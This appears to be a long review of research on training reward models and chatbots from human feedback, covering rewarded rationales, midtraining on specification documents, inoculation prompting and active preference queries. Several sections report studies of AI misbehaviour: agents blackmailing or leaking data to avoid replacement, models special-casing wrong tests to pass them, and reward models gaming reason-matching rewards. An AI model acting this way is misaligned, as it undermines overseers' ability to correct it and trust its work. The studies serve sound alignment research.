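The list of reasons for each comparison could combine points from several experts, and a model can miss some of them and still make valid points of its own. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. To judge whether 0.4 is low, we would need to know how well a new group of careful experts would reproduce the first group's reasons. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is easier to interpret because both were scored against the same lists.

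### Rewarding the reasons

Binghai Wang and colleagues then trained a generative reward model with a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second measures how well the reasons match, using average precision, a formula from research on search engines:

$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times R_{\text{reasons}},\qquad R_{\text{reasons}}=\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k}P_k\,m_k.$$

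Here $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 if it doesn't, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose people gave four reasons and the model lists five. If its first and third reasons match, it scores $(1+\tfrac23)/4\approx0.42$. If only the fourth and fifth match, it scores $(\tfrac14+\tfrac25)/4\approx0.16$. The score is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the list. If no reason matches, the score is 0 even when the verdict is correct.

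The researchers compared this with a model that they trained in the same way but rewarded only for verdicts.

| Model | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

As expected, consistency rose on HelpSteer3, since the reward was for this kind of match. It rose by only 1.4 percentage points on creative writing, which other annotators had judged. More strikingly, training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Both models received nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so the developer could not have noticed the decline from that reward.

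Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts on other tests. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. The larger of two models, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on it, compared with 84.9% with verdict-only training. On JudgeBench, which uses hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the same model scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7%. A chatbot trained with this reward model scored 69% on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one trained with the verdict-only model. On a set of hard prompts, the difference was two points and the error margins overlapped.

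Zongqi Wang and colleagues used a more lenient reward. A correct verdict earns 1 point whatever the critique contains, so a lucky guess still counts, and it earns a bonus if the critique's main points match the human ones closely enough. They report an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks for their 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. The average without the bonus was 61.6%, so the bonus added about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the reported averages. The effect on a chatbot was clearer. When four language models compared the answers, the chatbot trained with the bonus won 52% of the time and lost 39%, although its answers were shorter.

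This training also showed how a model can exploit a reward for reasons. At first, the researchers rewarded the share of human points that the critique covered. The model learned to list too many points, and its judgements got worse, so they switched to a measure that also penalises points no human had made. In long training runs, the model then earned extra reward by repeating the same criticism, so they told the matching model to check for repetition.

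Human critiques were available for about 36,000 of their 164,000 comparisons. In an earlier experiment, they gave the bonus only on the half of the data that had critiques, and this worked worse than ignoring the critiques. They attribute this to the inconsistency between the two halves. To fix it, they trained another model to predict the bonus where there was no human critique, and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. With critiques for only half of the data, this did about as well as having them for all of it. ReCouPLe did well with reasons on a quarter of the pairs, so not every method that uses reasons has trouble when some are missing.

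### Does the written reason drive the verdict?

The measures above compare one text with another, so a model could learn to list the faults people usually mention and still choose whichever answer is longer. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. Rewarding the verdict as well makes it more likely that both are right, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons produce the verdict.

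Editing the answers is a more direct test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to ordinary reward models, which output only a score. They trained a separate language model, the explainer, to look at two scored answers and propose which qualities the reward model had responded to. Another language model then made two edits for each proposed quality. It added the quality to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's score. The rest of each answer was supposed to stay the same.

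In the medication example, suppose a reward model scores A above B, and the proposed reason is that A is short. The editing model would cut B to two sentences but leave its false claim, and expand A to five paragraphs without adding errors. If B's score rises and A's falls, the reward model rewards brevity. If neither score changes, the explanation is wrong.

He and colleagues turned the results into training data. They first trained the explainer on reasons written by GPT-4o, then had it propose several reasons for each pair and trained it to favour those that passed both edits over those that did not. The table gives the results for one of their three reward models. The middle column shows how often a language model given only the explanation correctly predicted which answer the reward model had preferred.

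| Source of the explanation | Explanation predicted the preferred answer | Reason passed both edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before training on edits | 73.6% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after training on edits | 91.6% | 48.4% |

The explainer's best result on the editing test, across all the reward models, was the 48.4% in the last row. Even then, more than half of the reasons failed at least one edit, though the explanations pointed to the right answer over 90% of the time. An explanation can therefore predict a verdict without identifying what caused it. Some true reasons may have failed because the editing model changed something else, such as the tone. But a developer who judged explanations only by how well they predict verdicts would trust them far too much.

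The same tests can reveal unintended preferences. From 50 pairs of answers, the researchers identified six features that one reward model seemed to favour without good cause, including padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. For instance, they added an unfounded claim of 80–90% confidence to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

To remove these habits, they inserted the features into answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. On a benchmark of such tricks, the reward model in the table improved from 70.2% to 77.8%. But training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data also raised the score to 74.8%, so the targeted edits account for about 3 of the 7.6 points. For the strongest of the three reward models, the edits accounted for less than half a point.

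Somebody still has to decide which of a reward model's habits are faults. He et al. used a language model, GPT-5.5, to pick out features that seemed unrelated to an answer's quality. An editing test can show that a reward model gives higher scores to answers with statements of uncertainty, but it can't show whether the principal wants those statements. A principal who runs a medical service, for example, might want more of them.

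He and colleagues tested reward models that give no reasons, but the same edits would work on a generative one. If the model's critique gives B's false claim about ibuprofen as the reason for choosing A, the developer can correct the claim and see whether the verdict changes.

### Whose reasons should the model match?

Raters can miss valid reasons. If a model chooses the right answer because of a real fault that no rater mentioned, multiplying the verdict and reasons scores gives a reward of zero, the same as for a wrong verdict. An extra correct point can also reduce the reward. Suppose raters gave three reasons and the model lists two of them, for a score of $(1+1)/3\approx0.67$. If the model adds a real but unmentioned fault at the top of its list, the score falls to $(\tfrac12+\tfrac23)/3\approx0.39$. This would do most harm where the model is better than the raters at finding errors.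 The gentler reward is better in this case because a correct verdict still earns its point.

Binghai Wang and colleagues also removed much of the disagreement between raters before measuring anything. They told GPT-5 to ignore conflicting statements and keep only points about faults when it broke up the experts' explanations. In one case, several people had commented on two replies to a claim that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a colleague. One person praised a reply for naming the correct person, another complained that the same reply hadn't pointed out the user's mistake about the name, and the merged list left out the praise. For creative writing, the researchers dropped comparisons on which annotators disagreed, reducing the set from 350 to 207. This gives cleaner data for measuring a model, but the discarded cases are the most likely to show that raters had different goals.

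A model may learn all the raters' reasons without learning how to weigh them. In the medication example, the three raters would list three faults in B: it is false, it is long and it doesn't suggest checking with a pharmacist. A model that named all three would get the maximum score. It could then correctly write that C is accurate and D is short without having learned whether accuracy or brevity matters more. The formula rewards a model for putting human reasons ahead of its own, but it gives all the human reasons equal weight.

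In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built models that predict the preferences of people in five countries. For each recorded choice, a language model wrote explanations of why someone with that person's background might have made it, drawing on theories of personality, culture and morality. The researchers placed these explanations before the answers in the training data but excluded them from the loss, so the models weren't trained to reproduce them. They argue that any choice has several equally plausible explanations, and that a model that learned to reproduce them would be fitting arbitrary ones.

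On average, the resulting models matched survey data and cultural norms from the five countries 8.6% better, in relative terms, than the best alternative. This figure is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much leaving out the words contributed. The explanations were also guesses, written by a model that had already been shown the choice. The case for learning from the words would be stronger if raters had supplied the reasons themselves.

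The strength of that case depends on the raters' role. If they are contractors, the best list to compare a critique with would be one the company wrote. If they are users judging for themselves, a model that learns to give only the most common reasons would misrepresent users who have other reasons.

### When rationales lower accuracy

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on explanations can make a model worse. They used 18 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to judging whether a review is positive. For each task they trained the language model LLaMA-2-7B twice, once on questions and answers alone and once with an explanation before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

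The explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, including most of those that involved classifying or interpreting a text. They raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets. The pattern held when the researchers changed the training settings, used other models of similar size, and had stronger models write the explanations.

To find out why, they replaced the explanations with meaningless sequences of the same length. The harm disappeared, so it came from the explanations' content, not the extra text. They also examined 100 questions that the model trained on explanations got wrong and the other model got right. In 57 cases the explanation was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, in 23 it only restated the question, and in 2 the answer didn't follow from it. One question asked for the topic of a news story about Sun Microsystems postponing a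 conference. The explanation focused on the company's decision and gave the topic as business, but the correct answer was science and technology.

Training on explanations made the model's confidence a better guide to whether it was right on 12 of the 18 tasks, including some where accuracy didn't improve. The researchers measured confidence by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed. A reward model with this property might be less confident on the pairs that divide raters, though the researchers didn't test reward models.

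These results come from a small model that copied another model's explanations, and models have improved greatly since. The generative reward models described above wrote their own critiques and were rewarded for good ones, so they should be less likely to imitate the form of an argument without its substance. But the experiments on rewarding reasons only compared critique-writing models with each other, so they show that good critiques are better than bad ones, but not whether a reward model should write critiques at all.

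Zongqi Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary reward models on their seven benchmarks. The best one with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, well above the 63.4% of their own 7-billion-parameter model. Among larger models, their 32-billion-parameter critique writer averaged 73.0%, slightly more than the 71.8% of an ordinary reward model with 70 billion parameters. The models had different training data and starting points, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing a critique, but they do show that a small reward model can judge well without writing one.

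## Which goal does a system adopt when its training examples fit several?

Developers also train chatbots, and agents that carry out tasks, directly on examples of good answers. Like labels, these examples can fit several goals. A chatbot trained on a thousand replies like A, the short, accurate, cautious one about ibuprofen, might end up aiming for accuracy, brevity or caution. In 2026 several groups of researchers tried to control which goal a model would adopt by having it read an explanation of the examples before it was trained on them.

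### Two values from the same cheese

A language model normally learns to predict ordinary text and then trains on example conversations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) added a stage in between. Li, Wichers and colleagues generated a large, varied collection of synthetic documents discussing what a specification requires and why. The model learned to predict these documents in the same way as ordinary text, before training on the conversations.

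In their simplest experiment, the conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have this preference because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or because of its taste. The researchers wrote two specifications, one attributing the preferences to affordability and the other to a fondness for things associated with America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about one specification, and then trained both on the same cheese conversations.

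The two models then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

Documents in praise of American culture might make a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next. The more interesting possibility is that they change what the cheese conversations teach. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects. Let $T$ be how often a model gives pro-American answers. The first subscript is 1 if the model read the documents, and the second is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. The quantity of interest is

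$$T_{11}-T_{01}-T_{10}+T_{00}.$$

Suppose an untreated model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time, the cheese conversations alone raise this to 45%, and the documents alone raise it to 55%. If neither changes the other's effect, the gains of 5 and 15 points add up, and both together give 60%. If both together give 75% instead, the extra 15 points show that the documents have changed what the model learns from the cheese conversations.

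Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models with both values, giving twelve sums. Six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for America but not for affordability. The replication used one training run per condition instead of the original four, and it lacked some of the original data and scoring code. Even so, the explanation seems less reliable at controlling what a model learns than the first experiment suggested.

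### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers from its messages that it may be replaced, and has the chance to prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The training conversations were single exchanges in which the model had no tools. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

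The table shows how often two open models misbehaved. The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, trains the model on conversations in which it writes out its reasoning before each answer, and does not use the documents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Comparison method | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

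When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they measured 3% and 11% for the last row, so this result holds up better than the one about cheese. But the specification dealt directly with self-preservation, so the models only had to apply a stated principle in an unfamiliar setting, which is easier than inferring an unstated one.

With enough examples, the documents may become unnecessary. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The documents helped at every size. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the conversations contained no written reasoning, and about a tenth as many when they did. But at the largest sizes, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents if the conversations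 contained written reasoning. Both methods nearly eliminated the misbehaviour at those sizes, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

The researchers also used the method to compare three ways of writing a specification. All three had the same five rules. One had nothing else, another explained the reasons for each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules, to about the same length as the version with reasons. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour overall. They differed more in how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

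| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule's wording can support several readings. AI judges, for example, disagreed about how to interpret OpenAI's specification. Explaining the reason for a rule excludes readings that would defeat its purpose, which may be why reasons helped more here than the same amount of extra detail.

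### When examples contradict the explanation

Baines and colleagues built a fictional world to test how firmly an explanation holds. In it, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, following either a charter or the profit motive. The charter favours qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year and never mentions cost, while the profit motive favours the cheapest crew. They had GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, read documents about clerks with one goal or the other. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which both goals favoured the same crew, and tested it on assignments where the goals conflicted. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with examples favouring the opposite goal.

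| Goal in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples only | Followed it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column is a clearer demonstration than the cheese experiment, because the examples were designed to fit both goals and the documents determined which one the system adopted. In the second column, a few examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents.

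The model that had read about the charter had more reason to switch to profit than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of its examples fitted both goals equally well, so they were no evidence for either, and all 164 examples that distinguished the goals favoured profit. If those 164 were corrections from the principal, switching would be the right response. If they were mistakes, the documents gave little protection against them.

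The same excuse doesn't apply to the email agents. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the conversations in that experiment, Qwen2.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%, even though the other 98% still followed the specification. Without the documents the rate would have been 65%, so they helped considerably. With 20% of the conversations reversed, the rate was 67%, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% were reversed.

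After training on the 164 profit examples, the clerk that had read about the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation roughly as often as before, so asking the clerk about its goal would not have revealed the change.

The documents were also only partly successful at getting models to follow rules that the training examples never showed. In another test, the training examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, reading the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. This is discouraging because a principal can't supply worked examples of cases they haven't foreseen.

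The training method also mattered. After imitating ambiguous examples, a version of Gemma that had read about the charter was 34 percentage points more likely to follow it than a model that hadn't read about it. After reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models came to prefer the cheaper crew. Picking the cheapest crew takes a single comparison and earned full reward, so reinforcement learning may have found that strategy first. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

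### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has used related methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and so never showed how to behave as an agent with tools.

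The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to misbehave. Training on these reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even less well. The researchers think that this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

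They then generated answers to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about an AI agent's role in the world and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. These answers were also refusals to misbehave, but with longer discussions of ethics. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so quantity doesn't explain the difference.

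Two of the transcripts show what changed. In one from the original set, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats could have sabotaged a rival system. Before declining, it mostly discussed how unsafe the rival was and what this meant for its own goals. In one from the improved set, an assistant in a similar position reasoned that altering performance data would be falsification and decided to report its concerns openly. A model could learn from the first transcript that sabotage is a serious option that the assistant happened to reject this time.

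The comparison doesn't isolate reasons perfectly. The extra instructions also told the model to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans, so the answers may have differed in what the assistant did as well as in why. The reasons being compared were the explanations in the visible answers. The researchers had switched off the model's separate private reasoning for these datasets, so the result isn't direct evidence of what caused the answers.

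Training on three million tokens of advice about ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, which had brought it down to about 1%. In the smaller dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude itself has no chance to misbehave. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the people responsible should choose it, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

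The advice model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which matters because training close to a test can improve the score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in situations very different from the test far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly lower than before training. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so this too is evidence that good examples help in general, not only that explanations do.

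Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe themselves, so they had learned about a character without fully adopting it.

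OpenAI had less success with a different version, described in March 2026 in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs choosing well, and another on documents about AIs choosing badly. After both copies had also trained on mathematics and coding, they scored about the same on tests of agents, and no better than a copy trained on neither set of documents. This shows that the effect of stories about AI can wear off. But the experiment didn't test what Li and colleagues proposed, because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so there were no examples of good behaviour for the documents to explain.

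Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied the two-stage method to Gemini 3 Flash and found that the second stage, training on example chats, was effective at instilling traits that carried over to new situations. How much the documents contribute probably varies with the model and the trait.

### Correct answers that taught the wrong lesson

Anthropic's researchers generated answers under a good instruction, then deleted the instruction before training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports the results of doing the same with a bad instruction.

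They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. The procedure had three steps:

1. **Generate.** An instruction told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model hacked 28% of the time.
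2. **Filter.** The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked the resulting dataset by hand. It had 146 examples.
3. **Train.** They deleted the instruction and trained the model on the remaining answers, including the reasoning before each program.

The model hacked more often after training than before, even though none of the programs in the training data contained a hack and the new test problems were of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, training on the same answers made the model hack less.

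They attribute this to the reasoning. In a language model's review of the traces, 50% contained a mention of a test case, 32% a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% a recognition that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the trace included the error and a possible condition to get round it, but the final program was correct. A rater who saw only the program would rightly have approved it, but training on the whole answer also trained the model to reason about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

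Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in them seems to express it. This works best when the two models are closely related, so the researchers tested it by training other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But all three hacked more than they did when trained with the instruction left in, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Azarbal, who ran the experiments, later wrote that suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning of the deleted instruction probably both contributed.

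Readers of the post suggested that the filter might be responsible. Some problems are hard to hack, and on those a model trying to hack can only talk about it. If the filter removed the problems that were easy to hack, the remaining answers would contain as much hacking as their problems allowed. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because the ten often included an honest solution even when the problem was easy to hack.

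There was also disagreement about what the training had reinforced. It made certain written reasoning more likely, but it may not have strengthened the internal process that produced the correct programs, since many changes inside a model can make the same text more likely. Training on the programs alone would show how much the written reasoning matters, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test. They don't think that deleted instructions explain why leading models game tests in practice. Their result comes from a single kind of coding task, but it shows that judging final answers correctly doesn't guarantee that a model learns good behavior.

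### Asking for the fault during training

In October 2025 two groups described inoculation prompting, a method that changes the instruction in the training examples but not the answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary letters.

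Tan and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from behaviour to which it already gives a high probability. Training on an example minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, and the model would reply in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction to do so and 99% of the time with one. The choice of language then contributes about 4.6 to the loss without the instruction and 0.01 with it. With the instruction, the model has almost nothing left to learn about replying in Spanish, but it still gives capitals a low probability, so it can still learn to use them.

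Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against a spurious feature. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. The model learned to rely on ambiance and did badly when the researchers reversed the pattern. When they told it during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, it relied on the feature less afterwards, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the medication example, a developer who suspected that raters were rewarding brevity could add "keep it short" to the training prompts, so that the chatbot would learn less of a general tendency to be brief from the short answers.

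These experiments have a common pattern, which also includes *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026).

| Experiment | Instruction when the answers were written | Instruction during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching Claude why | Consider the ethics | None | Less misconduct |
| Perfect labels | Pass the tests | None | More hacking |
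| Inoculation prompting | Not part of the method | Show the unwanted behaviour | Less of that behaviour |
| Recontextualization | Don't misbehave | Misbehaviour is allowed | Less misbehaviour |

In each case, the model seems to learn from the difference between the answer and what the training instruction would lead it to expect, so it learns more from a well-behaved answer if the instruction invited bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that misconduct fell further when they trained on well-behaved answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing.

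Small changes in wording can spoil the effect. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong solutions by telling it during training to "behave as if" the solution was correct, which worked much better than "respond as if". Tan and colleagues found that certain prompts could still bring out the unwanted behaviour after training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that in a related method, a prompt containing the cue "quarantine" raised a model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

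### Who supplied the reason?

Li and colleagues wrote both explanations for the cheese preferences, and each fitted the preferences. If the person behind them just disliked soft French cheese, both models learned the wrong value, and nobody could have discovered this from the cheese conversations. A developer could likewise write documents explaining that reply A about ibuprofen is better because it is accurate, and the chatbot would then probably favour the long, accurate answer C. Documents praising brevity would make it more likely to favour the short, inaccurate answer D.

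So these methods can convey a goal that the developer already knows, but they don't discover one from feedback. Inoculation prompting also depends on prior knowledge, since someone must know that ambiance shouldn't count before writing an instruction about it. This isn't a problem when raters only extend the principal's own judgement. Anthropic knows why it doesn't want Claude to blackmail people, but it can't list every situation in which the reason applies.

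This is a serious obstacle when the raters are users choosing for themselves. Suppose users prefer A because it is short, but the company writes documents saying that users value caution. The chatbot will learn to be cautious, and the users' choices between A and B will seem to confirm that the company understood them. Their feedback could still correct the mistake if it included cases where brevity and caution favour different answers. In the trading world, 164 examples were enough to overturn the explanation because the two goals favoured different crews in them.

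## Which further questions would separate the rival goals?

A developer who doesn't know what a principal wants can search for cases like those 164, where the candidate goals favour different choices.

### Choosing the next comparison

Suppose the developer thinks the principal wants accuracy, brevity or caution, and gives each goal a probability of one third. After each verdict, Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have given that verdict, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Someone with any of the three goals has a 73% chance of preferring the short, accurate, cautious reply A to B. Another verdict for A multiplies all three probabilities by 0.73, and rescaling returns them to one third. A verdict for the long, accurate answer C over the short, inaccurate answer D changes the probabilities, because how likely that verdict is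 depends on the goal.

| Goal | Probability before | Chance of preferring C to D | Probability after one verdict for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Brevity | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Caution | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If C wins seven of ten such comparisons, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.01 and 0.31. Caution is hard to rule out this way because C and D are equally cautious. To separate caution from accuracy, the developer should switch to pairs in which the two conflict.

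With more goals and more possible questions, the developer needs a way to rank the questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use expected information gain. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$ and an unknown goal $w$, it is

$$I(w;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A two-way answer has an entropy of 1 bit if both outcomes are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is the developer's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew the goal. For A against B, both terms are 0.84, so the gain is zero. For C against D, the first term is 1 and the second averages 0.89, so the gain is about 0.11 bits. The developer should therefore ask about C against D.

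The second term matters because a question can be useless even when its answer is hard to predict. An earlier method, volume removal, in effect chose questions whose answers the developer could least predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing a person two identical options is optimal by that standard. In a less extreme case, a household robot might ask whether someone would prefer it to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can answer reliably. Information gain favours questions that people with different goals would answer differently and confidently. If the developer replaces C and D with a pair that differ three times as much in accuracy and brevity, the chances of preferring the accurate answer become 95%, 5% and 50%, and the gain rises to 0.48 bits. In simulations and a user study, the easier questions also led to faster learning.

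Questions take up people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that, under this objective, the robot should stop asking when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its gain. Somebody still has to decide how many bits a minute of a rater's time is worth. The calculation also requires a probability distribution over goals, which is easy with three candidate goals but hard when a large neural network represents the goal. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier work used only small reward models, such as linear ones.

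### Asking about what earlier feedback missed

A developer rarely starts with equal probabilities for the rival goals, and earlier feedback can leave the developer confident of something false. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that had learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some features, such as how close a coffee cup came to a person. Their method keeps what the robot learned about the features the teacher handled well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. The most informative question is then about a neglected feature. In simulations, the method's results were 13% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11% better after ten.

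The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected starting point and these explanations each improved learning, and they worked better together. Participants were told the goal in advance, so the study measured how well they could convey it, not whether the method could discover their own goals.

In the simulations, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, explanations that directed attention to it helped at first and then made the results worse. The answers showed how to treat that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Raters told to look only at accuracy would likewise prefer C to D however much the principal cared about brevity. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, which a developer needs to know to choose between rival goals.

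### Why passive collection isn't enough

Many developers collect users' comparisons of replies during chats. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a user's goals influence both what the user asks and how the user judges the replies, and that such data mix the two effects. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions, get replies full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people. A reward model trained on their choices can't distinguish whether jargon suits the question or the person asking it.

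Statisticians call this confounding. To predict how people with a given goal would judge a new kind of reply, the developer needs two conditions to hold:

- Among people with the same goal, nothing else may influence both which replies they see and which they prefer.
- People with each goal must have some chance of seeing every relevant combination of features.

The second condition can nearly fail even when a dataset looks varied. If the differences in two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs in which the qualities favour different answers is

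$$\frac12-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Two qualities favor different responses in 50% of pairs when they are uncorrelated, 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of correlation using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. They trained reward models on labels that depended on both qualities. At a correlation of 0.6, the models were 67.8% accurate on new pairs of the same kind but 59.7% accurate on pairs where the qualities conflicted.

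Their case study used the relabelled Anthropic data from the work on hidden context. Simulated users judged replies by either helpfulness or harmlessness. In the original data, the type of prompt always matched the goal. The researchers varied the share of matching prompts from 100% to 50%, where prompt type and goal were unrelated. They gave each reward model the user's goal and tested the model on mismatched prompts, such as a provocative prompt whose replies were judged for helpfulness.

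| Matching prompts in training | Simple model | Separate output for each goal | Separate outputs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

Adversarial training penalises the model if its internal representation of a reply reveals the user's goal, which discourages it from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. This helped when the data included some mismatched prompts, but without them all three models did little better than guessing. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that more examples from a biased judge only make the biased estimate more precise.

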